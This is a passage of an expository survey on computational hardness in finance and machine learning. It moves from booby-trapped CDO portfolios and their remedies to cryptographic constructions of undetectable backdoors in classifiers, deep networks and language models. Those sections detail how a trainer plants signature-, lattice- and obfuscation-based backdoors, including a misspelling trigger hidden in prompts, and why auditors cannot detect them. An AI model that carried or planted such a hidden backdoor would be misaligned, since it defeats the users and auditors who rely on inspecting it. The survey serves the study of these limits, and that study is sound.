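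Another reader of the Princeton CITP post replied that this would be a "theoretical earthquake". Finding the densest subgraph is NP-complete, so any problem in NP can be translated into it. If every graph without a dense subgraph had a short proof of that fact, every "no" answer in NP would have a short proof too. For example, whenever a school's timetabling problem had no solution, there would be a short proof that it had none. NP would then equal coNP, which few researchers believe.

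This reasoning concerns the worst case, so typical honest portfolios might still have certificates. The planted-subgraph assumption nearly rules this out. If a bank could efficiently produce certificates for most randomly drawn portfolios, a buyer could run the same method on any portfolio offered for sale. The method would usually succeed on an honest portfolio and never on a rigged one, since no valid certificate can exist for a portfolio that contains a trap. The buyer would then have an efficient test for traps, which contradicts the assumption that no such test exists.

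Weaker certificates exist, such as the upper bound from semidefinite programming, but in the example that bound is too loose to rule out a trap.

The argument applies to a bank that draws its pools at random and then looks for a proof that they are safe. The bank can avoid the problem by changing the payoff formula, letting someone else control the random draw, or using pools that mathematicians have already proved safe.

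### Payoffs that are harder to shift

A trap works because about √D lemons are enough to shift the number of defaults in a pool of D loans. The 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* proposes formulas whose payoffs shift only when there are many more lemons, which makes a trap easier to find.

The first formula is XOR, under which the product pays if an odd number of loans survive. With the model's default rate of 50%, one good loan keeps the chance of payment at exactly 50%, so the bank would have to fill the whole pool with lemons to change it. At a default rate of 10%, 20 good loans are enough to keep the chance within 0.6 percentage points of 50%.

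But an XOR product would be a strange investment because one extra default could make it pay, so its value would not track the quality of the loans. Arora and colleagues also point out that if the seller could influence the last loan after the others had been repaid or had defaulted, that loan would determine whether the product paid.

The second formula, a tree of majorities, avoids the first of these problems. It puts the loans in groups of three and counts a group as good if at least two of its loans survive. It then groups the results in threes and applies the same rule, repeating until one result remains. With k rounds there are 3^k loans, and the bank needs 2^k well-placed lemons to force a failure, because each group fails only if two of its three members fail. For D loans, that is about D^0.63 lemons, compared with the √D needed to shift an ordinary count.

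For example, six rounds use 729 loans. If 27 of them are lemons, a product that pays when most of its loans survive fails about 85% of the time. Arora and colleagues prove that a product built as a tree fails at most (1 + 27/64)/2, or about 71%, of the time. Both products would fail half the time without lemons.

The proof of safety for the tree depends on checking the pools after the loans have been repaid or defaulted. A bank needs 64 lemons to control a tree of 729 loans, and these add 32 defaults on average. About 9 in 1,000 honest pools would have that many extra defaults by chance, so they are weak evidence of tampering. To control a tree of 59,049 loans, the bank needs 1,024 lemons, and almost no honest pool would have as many extra defaults as those lemons cause.

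The contract could then fine the seller if a buyer found an overloaded group. But Arora and colleagues note that a bank choosing its pools under business constraints might create such a group without knowing it, and a buyer who found it by luck or effort could collect the fine. Replacing the fine with a refund would not help, because whoever knew about the group could wait to see how the investment performed before deciding whether to cancel the deal.

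The tree also lacks the safety that buyers of senior tranches want. The proof covers loans that default half the time, so the product pays only half the time. In their slides, Arora and colleagues call the design very preliminary, and the 2012 revision of the paper leaves the details to a future one.

### Drawing the pools in public

A simpler remedy is to keep the bank from choosing the pools. Arora and colleagues mention in a footnote that the bank could use random coins generated by a trusted public authority. Lipton points out that no authority is needed, because cryptographers know how two parties who distrust each other can agree on a random string.

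In the standard method, the bank and the buyer each choose a random number and commit to it without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers and add them, discarding any overflow. The result is random if at least one of them chose honestly. A published rule turns the result into a list of pools, which anyone can check by rerunning the rule. Lipton notes that letting the buyer draw the pools alone would be less fair, because a buyer who knew more than the bank could cheat.

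The bank has to number its loans before the draw. Even in an honest version of the example portfolio, for any 80 pools there is some set of 500 classes from which those pools take an average of about 44 loans each. If the bank could choose its lemons' numbers after seeing the draw, it would give them the numbers of those 500 classes. The pools would still be random, but the harm would be at least as great as from a planted trap with 40 lemons in each of 80 pools.

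Zuckerman raises a similar concern about pools that the seller derives from a scrambled version of the current time. The seller could try many times of day and many ways of naming the assets, then keep the most profitable combination. Using the digits of π instead would leave the seller less choice, but nobody has proved that those digits produce pools without dense groups. Even a fair draw can produce a bad portfolio by chance.

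### Pools with a built-in guarantee

Zuckerman's design, first presented in 2011, lets the seller put the lemons anywhere. The seller has to use a fixed, published graph that has no dense subgraphs, rather than choosing the pools. Testing an arbitrary graph for dense subgraphs may be intractable, but mathematicians can construct particular graphs and prove that they have none. The buyer only has to check that the seller used the published graph, by comparing two lists. A regulator could require the design, or a seller could adopt it to attract buyers.

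The graph is an expander, which means that any small group of assets appears in many different CDOs. If each asset goes into d CDOs, ℓ lemons take up dℓ places. The expander guarantees that those places are in at least (d − Δ)ℓ different CDOs, where Δ is small compared with d. For example, with d = 10 and Δ = 1, any 50 lemons take up 500 places in at least 450 CDOs. At least 400 of those CDOs contain exactly one lemon, and at most two could contain as many as 20.

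The seller therefore gains little from choosing the lemons' positions. If a good asset is worth δ more than a lemon on average, the 50 lemons lower the combined value of all the tranches by 500δ. Without a guarantee, moving the lemons might change the total value of the senior tranches by up to 500δ. Zuckerman proves that with the expander, the change is at most 2Δℓδ, which is 100δ here.

Most random graphs are excellent expanders, but certifying a particular one seems hard, for the same reason that honest banks cannot certify their pools. Zuckerman therefore starts from an explicit construction by Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan, which uses ideas from error-correcting codes and is proven to be an expander. The method splits any CDO with too many assets and then fills the empty places, so that every CDO is the same size and every asset appears equally often.

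Buyers still bear what Zuckerman calls the unavoidable lemon cost, the loss they would take if an honest seller placed the lemons at random. The design removes most of the additional cost of dishonest placement, but buyers cannot use it to learn how many lemons there are. If every asset were a lemon, the seller could gain nothing by rearranging them, but the CDOs would still be bad investments.

The model is more realistic than the 2009 one in that lemons can have some value and defaults can depend on shared factors such as the state of the economy. The theorem covers any tranche of a CDO, but not binary CDOs or CDO-squareds.

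It also requires lemons to be rare. They must fill fewer places than there are CDOs, whereas in the example portfolio 500 lemon classes fill 20,000 places in 1,000 CDOs. Zuckerman leaves such dense portfolios as an open problem. The explicit construction is even more limited. For a billion CDOs built from at least a billion assets, its general formula gives a nontrivial guarantee only if there are fewer than ten lemons. Like the theorem about traps, this remedy applies mainly to very large portfolios.

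### Derivatives that are hard to price without any cheating

Even with safe pools, some derivatives can be hard to value. In *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, Braverman and Pasricha (2014) show that compound options, which are options on other options, can be intractable to price even if the seller is honest and has no private information. According to Zuckerman, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This is a worst-case result, so typical compound options may still be easy to price. In the hard cases, the seller may be no more able than the buyer to work out the option's value, and no rule about how the seller assembles it would help.

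## Planting a backdoor in a trained classifier (2022)

A company that pays someone else to train a machine learning model is in much the same position as a buyer of CDOs, because the trainer makes many choices that the company never sees. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how a dishonest trainer can exploit this. They define what makes a backdoor undetectable and give three ways to build one. For each, they argue that an efficient method of finding the backdoor would solve a problem that researchers believe to be hard.

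### A bank and its loan classifier

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier sees each applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank holds back some past applications and checks how often the classifier decides them correctly.

That test measures accuracy on ordinary applications but would almost certainly miss unusual behaviour that only rare ones trigger. If one application in a billion triggers it, a test on 10,000 applications has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. Snoogle could therefore build the classifier so that a slight change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, guarantees approval. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people whom the bank would otherwise turn down.

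A real trigger would have to be longer than the one in this example. If it used only the last three digits of the amount, the bank could look for it by trying all 1,000 endings on a few rejected applications. The proofs need inputs large enough to contain a secret that nobody could guess, such as applications that include a photograph.

### Defining an undetectable backdoor

The definition involves three procedures:

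- Train is the honest training procedure that the client asked for. It learns from examples and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (reject).
- Backdoor learns from the same source of examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

"Nearby" means within a fixed distance γ. The distance between two lists of numbers can be the number of entries that differ or the straight-line distance.

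The backdoor is undetectable if h and h̃ are computationally indistinguishable, whatever the source of examples. An undetectable backdoor must therefore leave h̃ about as accurate as h, because otherwise measuring accuracy would tell them apart. This means that inputs that trigger the backdoor must almost never appear in ordinary data.

A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest training procedure, Train. If Train produced strange classifiers, a backdoored classifier could look equally strange and still meet the definition.

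The strength of the guarantee depends on what the client can examine. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it using only the model's answers to chosen inputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with the model's complete description, including every weight. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because anyone who has the weights can compute the model's answer to any input. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker standard for clients who see only averages, such as the overall error rate, but they don't need it for any of their constructions.

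### Backdoors that outsiders cannot copy

Snoogle's customers would see how the service had altered their applications. A customer who could use this to work out how to alter other applications could set up a competing service. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing backdoored inputs does not help anyone create new ones.

The definition of non-replicability has to be comparative, because many classifiers have weaknesses that anyone can exploit. An attacker succeeds by producing two inputs that are close together but get different answers from the classifier. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker who can obtain backdoored versions of inputs of their choice, there is an efficient attacker without this access who succeeds almost as often.

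The attacker may not reuse a backdoored input that the key holder supplied. Otherwise the attacker could succeed trivially by pairing that input with an unaltered neighbour and presenting the pair as a new discovery.

### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

The most general construction works with any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it through a simpler version that uses a secret checksum. They divide the entries of the input into n groups, with n around 2,000, and choose a secret bit for each group. The altered classifier counts the non-negative entries in each group. If the count is odd in every group whose secret bit is 1 and even in every group whose secret bit is 0, the sign of one chosen entry decides the answer. Otherwise, the altered classifier gives the same answer as the original.

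An input passes this check by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the bank would almost certainly not find the backdoor by submitting applications. Someone with the secret bits can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one entry per group. But the classifier contains the secret bits, so anyone who reads it can find them. Anyone who knows the groups can also work out the bits from a single backdoored input.

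A digital signature scheme removes the secret from the classifier. The signer can sign any message with a private signing key, and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on that assumption.

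The backdoored classifier treats its input as three parts: a main part w, a single bit y and a block σ that is long enough to hold a signature. Its rule is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with the private key and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is now the length of the signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, so the signature and the extra bit would fit into the lowest bits of 513 of them. About half of those bits would already be correct by chance, so Snoogle would change about 256 values, each by one step out of 255, which nobody would see.

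The proof of undetectability shows that an efficient detector could be used to forge signatures. The two classifiers give the same answer unless the input contains a valid signature, so a detector that only submits queries can tell them apart only if one of its queries contains a valid signature, produced without the signing key. A forger with only the verification key could build h̃, run the detector on it and check each query for a valid signature. Since nobody can forge signatures efficiently, no efficient detector of this kind exists.

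Reading the backdoored classifier does not help anyone find an input on which h and h̃ differ, because it contains only the verification key. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing backdoored inputs does not help an attacker make new ones. Suppose an attacker has seen many backdoored inputs and finds a new pair of nearby inputs with different answers. If the altered input contains a valid signature, the attacker has forged it. If it does not, the attacker has found a weakness of the original classifier, which someone could have found without seeing any backdoored inputs. To prove this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the verification key with one from a freshly generated pair, so that an attacker who holds the new signing key can create backdoored inputs without Snoogle's help.

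The construction also works in neural networks, since their units can imitate the logic gates of any circuit. One part of the network runs the original classifier, another checks the signature, and a final unit selects the answer. With a signature scheme based on lattices, the check takes only four layers. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights that carry out the check as easy to discover by inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the lattice version might look more natural but could not prove it undetectable. They also left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

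### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

To fool a client who reads the weights, the trainer can run the honest procedure and tamper only with numbers that are supposed to be random. Goldwasser and colleagues do this with Random Fourier Features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. It has three steps:

1. Draw m vectors g₁, …, g_m, each with d independent entries from the standard normal distribution, and m random numbers b₁, …, b_m between 0 and 1.
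2. Turn each input x into m features, φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of gᵢ and x and adding up the results.
3. Use the training examples to choose weights w₁, …, w_m, and classify x by the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

Only the last step depends on the examples. The result is a neural network with one hidden layer, whose hidden weights keep their initial random values.

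The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector, the backdoor key, then draws each gᵢ from a different distribution, which makes ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ almost exactly a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Everything else follows the honest procedure. The key holder activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input.

Adding the key to an input changes the sign of every feature. For example, suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, so the feature is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ is 2.5, the sum becomes 2.6 and the feature becomes cos(5.2π), or about −0.81. Adding a half-integer shifts the angle by an odd multiple of π, which changes the sign of the cosine. The weighted sum of the features then changes sign too, whatever weights the training produced, and so the answer flips.

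The inner products are not exactly half-integers, so each feature is slightly off. Together, these errors can change the weighted sum by about √m times the size of one error. The proof therefore assumes that the sum is never too close to zero on valid inputs, and it makes the errors small enough not to affect the sum's sign.

The rigged vectors are hard to recognize because they look normal in every direction except one. Honest vectors form a smooth round cloud, while rigged ones lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key, a distribution called "Gaussian pancakes". For a key of length 6.3, the layers are about 0.16 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of 1. Layers this close together leave the cloud's average and variance practically unchanged, so methods that look for unusual variance or correlations don't detect them. Someone who knew the key's direction would see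 the layers immediately in a histogram along that direction.

Undetectability depends on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random normal vector and z is a number between 0 and 1, and must tell which of two versions they came from. In the first version, z is purely random. In the second, z is the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small error, where s is a secret direction and γ is now a scaling factor. Keeping only the vectors y from the second version whose z is close to 1/2 produces the pancakes.

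Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for CLWE would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). CLWE is therefore hard on average if this lattice problem is hard for quantum computers in the worst case, whereas the derivatives result directly assumes that a planted problem is hard on average. The belief that lattice problems are hard looks less secure after the discoveries of 2026.

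For the final step of the proof, suppose an auditor could efficiently tell backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. Then anyone with a list of vectors of unknown origin could use them to finish training a classifier, show it to the auditor and learn whether the vectors were rigged. That would contradict the hardness of CLWE.

To keep the alteration small, Goldwasser and colleagues make only a few randomly chosen entries of the key non-zero. A key with ℓ non-zero entries has length 2√ℓ. If each input has 10,000 entries, a key might change 100 of them and have length 20. The theorem allows ℓ to be any fixed power of the input size, however small the power. In practice, though, a small ℓ weakens the guarantee, because the proof relies on the hardness of a lattice problem in about ℓ dimensions, and such problems are easy when ℓ is small.

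This backdoor is white-box undetectable but easy to copy. Every activation adds the same vector, so a customer could subtract the original application from the altered one and obtain Snoogle's key. Even if Snoogle proved to the bank that it had run the agreed procedure on the agreed data, the backdoor could still be there. The bank would also need evidence that Snoogle had generated the random numbers honestly.

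### Building the cosine backdoor in code

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the cosine backdoor with the ordinary Python libraries NumPy and SciPy, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. In their main test, each input had 64 entries and the key changed 10 of them. The classifier had 1,200 features and was trained on 6,000 examples.

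The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key changed the answer for 87% of inputs, and repeat runs with the same settings gave 83% and 84%. Under the theorem, the key should change every answer. It fell short because the program used a tolerance of 0.1, accepting inner products within that distance of a half-integer. The possible error in the weighted sum was therefore about √1,200 × 0.1, or 3.5, which is too large to ignore. With a tolerance of 0.001, the possible error fell to 0.035 and the key changed 99.8% of answers.

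The tighter tolerance makes it harder to generate the vectors by trial and error. For keys with 32 or more non-zero entries, Collins and colleagues estimate that generating 1,200 vectors would take between 10 million and 100 million attempts. They therefore derived a formula for drawing suitable vectors directly. With this method, the key changed at least 99.9% of answers in all ten combinations of sizes they tried.

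They also ran six statistical tests. Three checked whether the entries of the random vectors followed a normal distribution and whether any direction had unusually high variance. The other three compared the answers and scores of backdoored and clean classifiers. None showed a significant difference, including when the key covered up to half of the input's entries.

This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. To check that the tests were sensitive, Collins and colleagues ran them on two clean classifiers and again found no difference. That shows the tests seldom give false positives, but not that they would detect a backdoor. None of the six tests checks for layers in an unknown direction, which is how these vectors differ from honest ones. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to establish whether CLWE is hard at these sizes. Their keys had at most 40 non-zero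 entries, while standard lattice cryptography works in hundreds of dimensions.

The experiment shows that the backdoor needs no specialized software. It also points to a risk for the attacker that the definition doesn't cover. If the bank stores the applications it receives, repeated use of the same key could leave a recognizable pattern in the records, even though the classifier shows no sign of tampering.

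### Outsiders can do better than the key holder

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Many models have them without any tampering. The 2022 paper shows that the key holder can create them at will, but does not compare the key holder with someone who has no key.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the cosine backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key makes possible. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation. The cosine backdoor scores below one on the paper's measure of backdoor strength, where a useful key has to score above one.

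The length of the key suggests why. In the main test by Collins and colleagues, the key had a length of 2√10, or about 6.3. The correlation between the cosine features of two inputs a distance r apart is exp(−2π²r²), which is already below 1% at a distance of 0.5. A random change less than a tenth as long as the key would therefore scramble the features almost completely, making the new answer close to a coin toss. An outsider could keep trying random changes until one worked.

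The experiment supports this explanation. As a control, Collins and colleagues added a random false key instead of the real one, and this changed 49% of the answers. They interpret this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to its own key. But it also means an outsider needs about two attempts on average to change an answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is about one in a thousand.

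The correction reduces what the trainer gains from planting the backdoor, but does not affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can find a suitable change without the key. The key is still somewhat useful to an applicant who has only one chance and cannot experiment on the classifier, because it works almost every time.

### A backdoor that rests on planted clique

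The remaining construction in the 2022 paper uses a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The honest training procedure draws m random normal vectors gᵢ. For an input x, the network computes max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) for each vector, averages the results and approves the input if the average exceeds a threshold. Only the threshold depends on the training data.

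The dishonest trainer chooses a secret direction ν with only k non-zero entries and draws the vectors so that their variance along ν is 1 + θ instead of 1. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds λν to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. This spreads out the inner products ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. Negative values still count as zero, so a wider spread raises the average and can push it over the threshold. The backdoor can only turn rejections into approvals, which is enough for Snoogle.

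Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every ordinary input has length 1, so its average is usually close to 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, for example, the key typically raises the average to about 1.20.

Detecting the extra variance is a version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction that has few nonzero entries and along which data vary unusually. An efficient way to detect weak directions of this kind would also detect planted cliques that are too small for any known efficient method. This backdoor therefore depends on an assumption closely related to the one behind the booby traps in derivatives. Its guarantee is white-box, but weaker than the one for the cosine backdoor. Eggen and colleagues point out that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

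The sizes in the paper's formal claim also need correcting. Goldwasser and colleagues let θ be constant when k grows more slowly than √d and the number of vectors is proportional to d. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter condition for the problem to be hard: θ = o(k√(log d / t)), where t is the number of vectors. With the sizes in the 2022 claim, θ must therefore approach zero as d grows.

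A constant θ is too large to hide the backdoor. Suppose d and m are both 10,000, the key has 16 equal non-zero entries and θ is 1. The auditor can calculate the variance of the weights attached to each input entry. For the 16 input entries where the key is non-zero, the true variance is 1.0625 instead of 1. An estimate from 10,000 weights has a standard error of about 0.014, so the estimates for these entries would be about 4.4 standard errors above 1 on average. About eight of them would exceed that level, and usually none of the other 9,984 would. The auditor would detect the backdoor and learn part of the key.

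Reducing θ to 0.1 defeats this check but makes the key less useful. With λ = 2, the key now raises the average from 0.40 to about 0.93, while a random vector of the same length raises it to about 0.89, because the average mostly reflects the length of the input. Ordinary inputs all have averages near 0.40, so the threshold has to be near 0.40 too, and either change would turn a rejection into an approval. An outsider can therefore do nearly as well as the key holder. Goldwasser and colleagues present this construction to show that their approach is flexible and say they did not try to optimize it.

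### Which models the proofs cover

The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The signature backdoor works in every classifier, but it is proven undetectable only to clients who cannot read the weights. The cosine and ReLU backdoors are meant to be undetectable even to clients who can read them, but they apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay random.

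Most neural networks in use have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Their weights do not follow a simple known distribution, so it is unclear what a backdoored network's weights would have to match. Choudhary and colleagues name this as one of the two main limits of the 2022 work. The other is that a trigger has to persist through every layer of a deep network. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would persist if training continued after the trainer planted it.

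### The consequence for certifying robustness

A client might want more than high accuracy, such as a guarantee that a classifier has no adversarial examples within some distance of any input. Researchers have developed training methods that aim for this robustness and methods for certifying it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certification.

Suppose that Train always produces perfectly robust classifiers and that someone has an undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can tell this classifier from a robust one. An efficient certifier that examines only the finished classifier must therefore approve both kinds about equally often. If it never approves a vulnerable classifier, it will almost never approve a robust one either. An honest trainer could then not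 prove to such a certifier that its classifier is robust, just as an honest bank cannot prove that its portfolio contains no trap.

The argument covers any robust training method, including future ones, for which an undetectable backdoor exists. It does not rule out methods that change how the client uses the classifier instead of certifying it as it is, and the 2022 paper proposes one.

The cosine backdoor is not an example of this problem, because the weakness that Christ and Gunn found also applies to honest cosine classifiers. If an outsider's method worked on backdoored classifiers but failed on honest ones, running it would reveal the backdoor, which would contradict the proof that the backdoor is undetectable. Honest cosine classifiers therefore have adversarial examples at least as close as the backdoored inputs, and a certifier would be right to reject both kinds of classifier. The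 signature backdoor does create the problem, since a trainer can add it to a perfectly robust classifier, but a certifier that reads the weights can see the signature check.

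## Extending the proofs to deep networks and language models (2024–2026)

The white-box proofs of 2022 relied on an exact description of the weights in an honest model. Nobody has such a description for deep networks after ordinary training. Later work has mostly avoided this problem by changing the definition of an honest model.

### Obfuscated networks

Software companies often scramble a program before releasing it, so that others can run it but not see how it works. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues assume that all trainers, honest or not, do this to every model. They use a strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. Boaz Barak, who later co-authored the derivatives paper, helped define it in 2001.

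An obfuscator turns a circuit, which is a network of logic gates, into another circuit that gives the same output on every input. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can determine which of them an obfuscated circuit came from.

The honest trainer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to the circuit before obfuscating it. The check uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. This trainer picks a secret seed and stores the generator's output in the circuit. If the least significant bits of an input contain both a seed that produces the stored string and a valid digital signature for the rest of the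 input, the circuit gives whatever answer the trainer chose. Otherwise it behaves normally.

To see why an auditor cannot detect the check, suppose the trainer had stored a truly random string instead. With a 128-bit seed, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed produces the stored string is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Almost certainly, no input could pass the check, and the circuit would always give the same output as the honest one. Obfuscation makes circuits with identical outputs indistinguishable, provided the honest trainer pads the honest circuit to the same size. Storing a generated string instead does not help the auditor, because no efficient test can tell it from a random one.

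Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why the trainer can't simply hide a logic puzzle in the circuit and use its solution as the key. Such puzzles are hard in the worst case, but for any particular puzzle there is a fast detector that has the solution built in. The proof therefore needs a problem that is hard on average, as the derivatives result does.

The result covers networks of any depth, and the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, which the 2022 work did not achieve. But the honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits. Some restriction on the honest training procedure seems unavoidable. For example, if the procedure made no random choices, an auditor with the training data could rerun it and compare the weights.

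This restriction makes the result less surprising than it sounds. Obfuscation is meant to ensure that someone with the weights learns little more than someone who can only query the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that backdoors can be hidden from people who only query. A client could also refuse to accept an obfuscated model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave open whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough.

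The method also extends to language models, where the input is text and has no least significant bits to alter. The extension assumes that the trainer has a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text and recovers it later. In the paper's illustration, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would take 128 words, about half of them misspelled, so a real attacker would need a less noticeable encoding.

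The delivered language model contains an honest model and a malicious one, and switches to the malicious one when a prompt contains the seed. This version leaves out the signature, because it is unclear which part of a text the trainer should sign. Anyone who obtained a triggered prompt and knew how to decode it could therefore reuse the seed.

### Backdoors that an auditor may find but cannot trigger

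In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Andis Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The resulting backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable, but according to Eggen and colleagues they are unelicitable, which means that no efficient method can find an input that triggers them, even with access to the weights.

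An auditor who reads the weights of a model with the 2022 signature backdoor can find the signature check, but cannot produce an input that passes it without the signing key. An unelicitable backdoor like this defeats testers who search for inputs that make a model misbehave, but does not necessarily defeat an auditor who rejects any model with suspicious machinery in its weights. By contrast, efficient auditors cannot detect the cosine backdoor, but outsiders can change the model's answers without the key.

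### A backdoor hidden from unlimited computation

Bogdanov and colleagues (July 2026) prove that some deep networks can contain a backdoor that even an auditor with unlimited computing power has little chance of detecting. The idea can be illustrated with 100 numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, each given a plus or minus sign and then added together. The total is typically about 10 in size, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose the signs, so by chance some give totals as small as 10⁻²⁹. Finding one of these choices is very hard, but someone who chooses the signs first and then adjusts the numbers to fit them knows one from the start. The adjusted list looks like an untampered one, because almost every random list has sign choices that work about as well.

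The backdoor applies this to many lists at once. The network has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix of m × n random normal numbers. Here m is much smaller than n, and training never changes the matrix.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only within fixed limits. The distortion β is the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one.
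- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has some precedent, but together they exclude most networks in use. Random matrices of this kind compress data while roughly preserving distances, some researchers make networks more robust by limiting how much layers can stretch distances, and digital data always have limited precision.

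The key z is a list of n random entries, each +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer draws the first matrix, A, so that every entry of Az is close to zero. Adding z to any input x then barely changes Ax, and the later layers cannot magnify the difference much, so the network gives x and x + z nearly the same output. Such a pair of inputs is called a collision.

Here the input changes but the output hardly does, the reverse of the 2022 backdoors, in which a small change to the input flips the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that collisions could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. But the key holder has less control than in the earlier constructions, because the pattern z looks like noise. The key holder cannot, for example, make a picture of one person collide with a picture of another. The researchers leave open whether a trainer could hide a stronger form of control.

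### How much the key is worth

An outsider might also find collisions, so the key is useful only if it produces better ones. Backdoor strength measures this as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance between x and x + z).

The outsider can read all the weights and choose any two different inputs. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an ability nobody else has.

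The main theorem is that any efficient training procedure that meets the three constraints has a backdoored version with two properties. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is Õ(√(m/n)), where Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The backdoor's strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), under standard assumptions about lattice problems.

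Suppose n is 10,000 and m is 100. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed strength is then about 10²⁷/β, but the distortion β can be large. The theorem allows leaky ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and typically multiply negative ones by 0.01. Each layer of them can multiply β by 100, so ten layers could reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10⁷. The first layer also has to compress the input heavily. With m = 1,000, the formula gives a strength below 1 even without distortion.

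### Why the key stays secret when the tampering leaves almost no trace

Total variation distance is the largest advantage any test can have in telling two random sources apart, however long the test takes. It is small here because honest matrices already contain sign patterns that work as well as z. The backdoored procedure produces each matrix with a probability proportional to its honest probability times the number of these patterns it contains. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little between matrices, so the two procedures produce nearly the same distribution.

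An auditor with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ sign patterns and find z, but this would not prove tampering, because the same search would also succeed on an honest matrix. Finding a booby trap in a large enough portfolio of derivatives would be strong evidence of tampering, because an exhaustive search of an honest portfolio of that size would almost certainly find none.

An outsider with limited time cannot use the patterns because they are too hard to find. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the best known efficient algorithm finds sign patterns that reduce the entries of Az to roughly a tenth of their usual size, while the key reduces them by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm that closed most of this gap would also solve lattice problems that researchers believe to be hard.

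The hardness assumption therefore has a different role than it did in 2022. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, auditors might be able to detect the 2022 cosine backdoor. The newer backdoor would stay as well hidden as before, but its key would lose its value because anyone could find collisions in both honest and backdoored networks.

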